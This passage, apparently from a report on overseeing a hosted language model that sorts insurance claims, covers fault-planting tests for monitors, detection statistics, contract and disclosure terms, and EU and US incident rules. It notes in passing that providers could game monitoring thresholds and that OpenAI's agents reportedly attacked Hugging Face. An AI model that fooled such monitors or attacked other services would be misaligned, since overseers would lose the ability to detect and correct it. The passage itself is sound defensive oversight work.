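To simulate a hidden policy change, the insurer can install a filter that deletes some of the words that describe injuries. Only the morning probes pass through it, so customers' claims are unaffected. Beforehand, the planner adjusts the filter until the sorter gets about seven of the 20 injury probes wrong, which matches the fault in the threat model. If the sorter got all 20 wrong, the fault would be too easy to catch.

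To test for substitution, the planner sends copies of 10% of yesterday's claims to a smaller model and puts its answers among those the insurer will replay. Customers keep the decisions they have already received. A session that replays 29 random claims should include at least one substituted answer about 95% of the time. If sessions detect the swap much less often, the sorter's answers may be too short to tell the two models apart, and the insurer should have the sorter write out its reasons.

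### How many trials are enough

Suppose the insurer plants 20 faults and its monitor detects all of them. The monitor's power could still be well below 100%. If each trial is independent and the power is $p$, the chance of 20 detections in a row is $p^{20}$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_L = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86.$$

If the true power were below 86%, a perfect score would therefore happen less than 5% of the time.

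| Faults planted | Faults detected | 95% lower bound on power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 47% |
| 20 | 19 | 78% |
| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |

The insurer can repeat the automatic part of a test 59 times, with 200 probes each time, for about €12 in fees. But 59 trials with the same filter would measure the monitor's power only against that filter, so the planner should vary the words the filter deletes. Tests that involve staff take much longer to accumulate. At one every three months, 20 trials would take five years.

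Trials can also show that a calculated detection rate is wrong. The insurer calculated that its probes have an 88% chance of detecting the tightened filter. If that is right, 20 trials should produce about 18 detections, and 13 or fewer would occur less than 1% of the time. If the result is that low, the insurer should look for a broken part or a mistaken assumption.

The insurer also needs results from days without a planted fault, because a monitor that raised an alarm every day would detect all 20 faults.

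### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used planted faults to test their screeners. Their X-ray machines can add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so the planted images also help keep screeners alert.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines added an image to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose detection rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher than another's had almost 50% higher odds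 of finding a real item in the covert tests.

However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. One likely reason is that some planted images look artificial. The insurer's planted faults may also be easier to detect than real ones, so even a lower bound of 86% may be too high for real faults.

The planted images also became less useful over time. At first, the airport needed 93 images per screener to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones with a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean no measurement error. By the last six months it needed 189, because most screeners were detecting nearly all the images. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%, and using more images for any decision about an individual. The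 insurer will never have that many trials per analyst, so it should use planted faults to judge its monitoring as a whole, not to grade staff.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, found that US officials had switched off the planted images on some new X-ray machines for long periods because the software was incompatible. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports reported no test results, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had no routine way of noticing which reports were missing. In October 2016, according to GAO, the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the results.

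The TSA also had trouble keeping its covert tests secret. Local testers often struggled to find people whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests, though the size of the gap is classified. The insurer should have someone from outside the claims team plant at least some of the faults.

A planted fault can also harm the people the system serves. In April 2006, an airport screener in Atlanta saw what looked like a bomb. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the software normally displayed "This is a test" after a short delay, but this time it didn't. Staff searched the bags and found nothing. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, affecting at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*.

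The screener behaved correctly, but the only way to learn that the bomb wasn't real was through the software that had failed. At the insurer, the manager who knows about a planted fault should therefore be reachable by phone throughout the test, and staff should have to call that manager before they stop payments or accuse anyone. The fault should also switch itself off at a fixed time.

### Faults that nobody thought to plant

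People planning a test can plant only the faults they can imagine. Wu (2026) ran into this limit in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* when trying to automate part of what a human reader does. The system used five fixed rules to detect warning signs, such as error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule detected one, a language model examined the text and had to quote its evidence word for word.

The fixed rules detected all six examples of known failures and raised no false alarms on four healthy texts, but they detected none of four new kinds of failure. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate for new failures could still be as high as 53%. The larger limitation is that 16 of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then left no text for the program to read.

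After Wu put the program into full use, it raised no alarms in the 12 days observed. Following a rule set in advance, Wu recorded the program's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) as undefined instead of calling the quiet period a success. The program also had ten silent failures of its own during development. In one, its connection to the live system did nothing.

The method of designing faults also affects what a test covers. In the OpenStack experiments, a tool that followed fixed rules produced silent failures in seven of 23 runs. Two language models that designed faults for the same functions produced silent failures in four of 22 runs and two of 21. Their faults also caused more visible crashes. With so few runs, chance could explain the gap. Still, an operator that lets a language model design the faults should check that they don't mostly cause crashes, which ordinary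 alarms would catch anyway.

The insurer can widen the range of planted faults by copying incidents from other companies and by asking people who didn't build the monitors to suggest faults. It should also have someone read the system's output without looking for any particular fault. Wu sets aside 30 minutes a week for this and found that it kept catching more than the automatic checks. A claims manager could spend the same half hour following a few claims from the customer's first message to the final letter. The hand checks cover only whether each claim went to the right pile, so they could miss a letter that quotes last year's policy.

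## Contracts, disclosure and legal duties

Several of the insurer's monitors, including exact replay and hash checks, need evidence that only the host can supply. Without a contract, the host could refuse to provide it or later stop providing it.

### Terms that follow from the threat model

For each signal that the host holds in the threat model, the insurer needs either a right to that signal or permission to run a substitute test.

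| Term | Threat it mainly answers | What the insurer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Hidden policy change | One named snapshot, with the same prompt, filters and precision, until the insurer agrees to move |
| Advance notice | Hidden policy change | 14 days' notice of any change to those items, or notice within 24 hours after an urgent security fix |
| Disclosure of precision and routing | Substitution | The precision, chip type, software version and sampling settings, and every company that may handle a request |
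| Log retention | Tampering | The model and route for each request, and the person, date and hashes for each replaced file, kept for 13 months |
| Permission to test | Substitution and hidden policy change | Probes, identity tests and replay without warning, and the right to show the results to an auditor or court |
| Return to the old version | Hidden policy change | The old version stays available for 60 days after a change |
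| Notice of incidents | Tampering | A call to a named person within 24 hours of a suspected intrusion |

The periods in the table are based on the insurer's detection delays. Fourteen days' notice is enough because the insurer can test a new version on old claims whose correct pile it already knows. Running 1,055 of these claims costs about €1, and an analyst can compare the error rates the same day.

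New claims may still go wrong in ways the old ones didn't. After a switch, the first batch of hand checks takes 21 days and has an 80% chance of revealing a three-point rise in errors. A second batch raises the chance to 96% after 32 days. If the host deleted the old version after two weeks, the insurer could not switch back to it once the checks were done.

Logs have to be kept for longer than the slowest monitor takes to find a fault. If staff review home policies once a year, they may find a fault that is nearly a year old, and logs kept for six months would no longer show how it began. A named contact prevents the kind of delay that followed OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

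None of these terms detects anything. A host that secretly uses a smaller model would probably sign a promise not to, so permission to test is more useful than the promise. Compensation is worth little if the contract limits it to a refund of fees. The insurer pays about €2 a day, so a full refund for 30 days of substitution would be about €60, while the missorted claims would have cost €240,000.

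A host also has little reason to negotiate with an insurer that spends only €730 a year. The insurer may do better to choose a host whose standard terms include most of the terms in the table, or to pay more for a deployment reserved for its own use. If the host refuses a term, the insurer should record the refusal in the threat model and rely on a monitor that doesn't need the host's consent.

### What standard terms offer

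Standard terms cover how models are named and retired better than how they behave. Much of the evidence in *Silent Updates* dates from around May 2026. At that time, the nine developers it scored applied their usage policies to the whole service, so a company could revise a policy without changing any version name. No company disclosed in its API replies which route a request had taken.

Some hosts automatically move customers to newer models. According to its release notes, Groq sends requests for older Llama names to newer variants. A customer whose program still uses an old name therefore gets a model it may never have tested.

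A customer's right to return to an old version depends on the seller as well as the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was about 11 months. Customers who need more time can sometimes buy access through a host such as Bedrock, but they should retest the model there because the host may use different filters.

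Permission to test is the weakest part of the standard terms, because most developers restrict benchmarking or competing uses. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against competing products, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. The case shows that a company may enforce the clause, but it is weak evidence of how a company would treat an insurer, because OpenAI, unlike an insurer, is a direct competitor.

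None of the seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot its chatbot was using, so an analyst who tests a prompt in the chatbot may not be testing the model that the sorter calls through the API.

### Duties inside the insurer

The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, says that proof of oversight should include a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, the event that requires action, the escalation route and a record of what happened. It does not accept an organisation chart as proof.

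A voluntary EU code for developers of general-purpose models offers a way to divide the work. As the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, companies that follow the code must assign four responsibilities. The insurer could adapt them as follows:

| Responsibility in the code | Possible holder at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A board committee that accepts the recorded gaps and sees every overdue alarm |
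| Risk ownership | One manager per row: claims for drift, the contract manager for policy changes and substitution, security for tampering |
| Risk support and monitoring | The analysts who run the probes, replays and hand checks |
| Risk assurance | Internal auditors who plant faults and check whether the owners acted |

The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, a contract manager who can't rent a machine for replay can do little about substitution.

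The person who writes a change to the prompt or the insurer's own filters shouldn't also approve it. Before approval, an analyst should run the 200 probes on the old and new versions and keep both texts and the results. The live system should load its prompt only from the approved store, because a written rule alone can be bypassed. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's existing review process to edit Grok's prompt.

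Stopping the sorter should be easier than restarting it. The claims manager on duty should be able to send all injury claims to handlers without asking anyone. Doing so adds about 200 claims to a day's work, while leaving a bad filter in place costs €12,000 a day. Restarting should require a retest and the agreement of whoever owns the row. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text, recommends a safe backup model, written instructions for likely incidents and a registry of versions that allows a rollback. It also recommends an incident team that includes lawyers and communications staff as well as engineers.

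The insurer should reopen the threat model when it confirms a fault that no row lists, when a monitor misses a planted fault, or when the host withdraws a right it had granted. It should also do so if the consequences of an error change, for example because handlers begin to rely on the internal search tool. FINOS recommends validating a system again after "material changes" but does not specify how large a change has to be.

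### Three triggers for disclosure

Regulators have the same difficulty with "material" and "substantial". Abraham and Bucknall point out in *Silent Updates* that the EU's guidelines on general-purpose models contain one indicative threshold, based on computing used, but it applies mainly to further training. Editing a prompt involves no training, however much it changes the answers.

They propose three triggers instead:

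| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift in benchmark scores beyond a threshold, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Behavioural drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component change | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

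Behavioural drift here means that the system changes while its name stays the same. In the insurer's threat model, this would count as a hidden policy change, because "drift" there refers to changes in the world. Abraham and Bucknall leave regulators to set the exact thresholds and periods.

Claude Code's length limit, which was in the system prompt from April 16 to 20, 2026, is a good test case. The component trigger would have applied immediately, regardless of Anthropic's test results. But with a seven-day disclosure period, the notice could have arrived three days after the limit was removed.

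The behavioural trigger would probably have applied too, if someone had measured answer length and included tasks with tool calls. A set of short factual questions might have shown nothing.

The capability trigger would have been much less reliable. Suppose the threshold were a three-point drop, about the size of the decline that Anthropic eventually found, on a test of 500 tasks. Because such tests are noisy, an unchanged model would cross that threshold about 15% of the time, and a model that had really lost three points would cross it only half the time.

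The component trigger is therefore the most useful of the three against silent failures, because nobody has to notice any harm first. But a company can disclose only the changes it knows about. A disclosure system that relied on staff to report their own edits would have missed the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in February 2025, but automatically comparing the running prompt with the approved one would have caught it.

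A notice may also describe what a change was meant to do rather than what it did. A notice of the March 2026 change that introduced Claude Code's caching bug would have sounded harmless, but customers could have compared its date with the dates of their own complaints.

### Objections to the triggers

Companies could game the thresholds by keeping answers stable on the official test prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but concede that neither would eliminate the problem. The component trigger has no threshold to game, but a company could still disclose almost nothing by writing only "improved safety systems" in its notice. A useful notice would have to give the date, the component and the kinds of request affected.

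Frequent notices could also overwhelm their recipients. If the host changed something twice a week, the insurer would get about 100 notices a year, and an analyst would soon start to skim them. The insurer can avoid this by making each notice trigger an extra run of the 200 probes, so that staff look only if the probes raise an alarm. At the threshold chosen earlier, 100 extra runs would add about €20 in fees and 2.6 false alarms, which would cost €2,600 to investigate. Prompt notices could save up to €15,000 a year by revealing hidden policy changes before the next morning's run. Automatic runs require machine-readable notices, and only two of the nine developers published a changelog in such a format.

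The third objection is that disclosing filters helps attackers. A fraud ring that knew the blocked phrases could avoid them, which is a strong reason not to publish the filter itself. The objection is much weaker against a notice that a filter for injury descriptions changed on a certain date, because an attacker can discover this by sending test requests, just as the insurer does. The full text of a filter could go to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

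Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist because the triggers would raise costs and reduce their freedom to make quick changes. They answer that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes. Those industries don't usually alter a product several times a week, however, so the comparison supports a duty to disclose more strongly than a full re-evaluation after every change.

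### The safe harbour for testing

Disclosure rules would help less if companies could still forbid customers to check the disclosures. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for outsiders who test a system in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a fixed period.

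The insurer might not qualify, because it would be testing the sorter to protect its own business. It would still need permission in its contract. Telling a host after the test is harmless, but telling it beforehand would let a dishonest host use the right model only on the day of the test.

The proposal applies most directly to developers that run their own models. Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models, which others can modify, for later work. In the insurer's case, the host controls the prompt, filters and routing, so it would make sense for the host, rather than the model's developer, to have the duty to disclose component changes.

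### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its monitoring duties on "high-risk" systems. The insurer's claims sorter probably isn't one, because the insurance entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. If the insurer used a similar system to price health policies, the duties would apply.

An insurer that wrote the prompt and assembled the system itself might have more duties than it expected, because it could be the system's provider as well as its *deployer*, the EU AI Act's word for an operator. The Act's definition of a provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* reproduces, includes any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. If the insurer bought a finished product, the vendor would normally be the provider.

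| Article | Main duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Provider |
| 26 | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk | Deployer |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Provider |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider |

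An amending regulation postponed many of these duties. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The dates for Articles 72 and 73 are less clear. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 12 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the same site's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the date when incident reporting began. But the postponed sections also contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is unclear which systems the reporting duty would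 cover.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. It specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, and for other systems it doesn't mention the model version, prompt or precision. A provider could therefore keep extensive logs that don't show that a model was swapped. Deployers only have to keep logs "under their control", which excludes the host's routing records unless a contract provides them.

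**Monitoring by deployers.** The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of its instructions for use. If the instructions mention only error messages and response times, a deployer could follow them and never notice a silent failure. The duty to suspend the system begins only when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk. Financial institutions, including insurers, fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial law. Whether that catches a silent failure depends on what those rules require the insurer to measure.

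**Monitoring by providers.** The European Commission's *Article 72* is the best of the four at addressing failures that nobody has noticed, because it requires providers to collect performance data "actively and systematically" without waiting for a complaint. It doesn't specify how many cases providers must check or how quickly. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to issue a template for monitoring plans, which would give providers three months before the Annex III duties begin.

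Spain's AI regulator has already published more detailed guidance. It advises providers to combine automatic alerts with regular accuracy tests, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. Only the accuracy tests could catch the garage fraud, and only if they used recent outcomes.

**Serious incidents.** Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if the incident caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it informs the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. An operator should therefore save the prompt, settings and logs before making repairs.

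These time limits all start when a company becomes aware of a failure, so none shortens the time a failure stays hidden. In the Medicare case, a similar 15-day rule could have made OpenAI tell the agency two weeks sooner, but it wouldn't have helped the company discover the act. Such a rule could even discourage monitoring, since a company that looks less closely becomes aware of fewer incidents. Article 72 partly counteracts this.

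Many silent failures would also fall below the threshold for a serious incident. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* lists four outcomes that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A missorted claim that costs €200 would rarely qualify. Sixty such errors a day for a month would cost €360,000, but it isn't obvious that they would count as one incident.

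In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the Commission's draft guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) assumes that one system causes one event. Their main concern is systems that affect each other, such as pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that pushed up prices without any agreement between sellers. The same assumption could also exclude from the guidance a single system that does a little harm thousands of times.

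### Duties of model developers

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the rule quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU began to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

According to act legal, the Commission recognises that early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices it, so it considers it essential that developers record such signs continuously. Continuous recording comes closer to dealing with silent failures than a reporting deadline does. But the incident reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The insurer may not receive one, so its contract still needs to give it a right to be told.

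The scope of the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents is open to dispute. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Rules in the United States

American bank regulators have long expected banks to check their models after launch. Solozobov cites SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, along with international banking standards, but objects that such rules assume the bank has outcome data, which doesn't yet exist when labels arrive late. The insurer can show this gap in each monthly report to the board by including the date of the latest claims with known outcomes, since a report dated June 30 may describe the sorter as it was in May.

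The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers obtain approval for changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they involve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan is designed for changes the manufacturer intends, so it wouldn't reveal drift, or a change that a supplier made without telling the manufacturer, unless the manufacturer's own tests happened to detect it.

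The insurer's contract could likewise let the host install security patches or replace a chip with one of the same type without giving notice, provided that the 200 probes and a replay session show no difference. Any other change would still require the usual notice.

State laws on frontier models (the most capable models) mainly concern catastrophic dangers. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Neither period starts until someone notices the incident. Failures such as an insurer's missorted claims fall far outside both laws.

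### What outside auditors can add

An auditor can see evidence that the host won't show to every customer, including its access records, hidden prompts and filters. The auditor can also compare the host's promises with its logs, and test the system with prompts the host has never seen.

Audits are slow to detect new faults. Even if an annual audit never missed a substitution, a host that began substituting at a random time would continue for six months on average before the audit, costing the insurer about €1.46 million. The insurer's own replay sessions would detect the substitution after about a day.

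Audit results can also go out of date, and a customer can't easily tell whether a report still describes the system it is using. The auditor should record the hash of the weights and the versions of the prompt and filters, and the report should lapse when the host discloses a change to any of them.

An outside auditor may be most useful for checking the insurer's own hand checks, since none of the insurer's monitors can reveal mistakes that the sorter and the checkers share. The auditor could send independent assessors to reinspect cars from claims that staff had marked as correctly sorted. If they reinspected 100 randomly chosen claims and found no mistakes, the true rate of shared mistakes could still be as high as 3%, or about €12,000 a day. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need to reinspect about 300 claims without finding a mistake.
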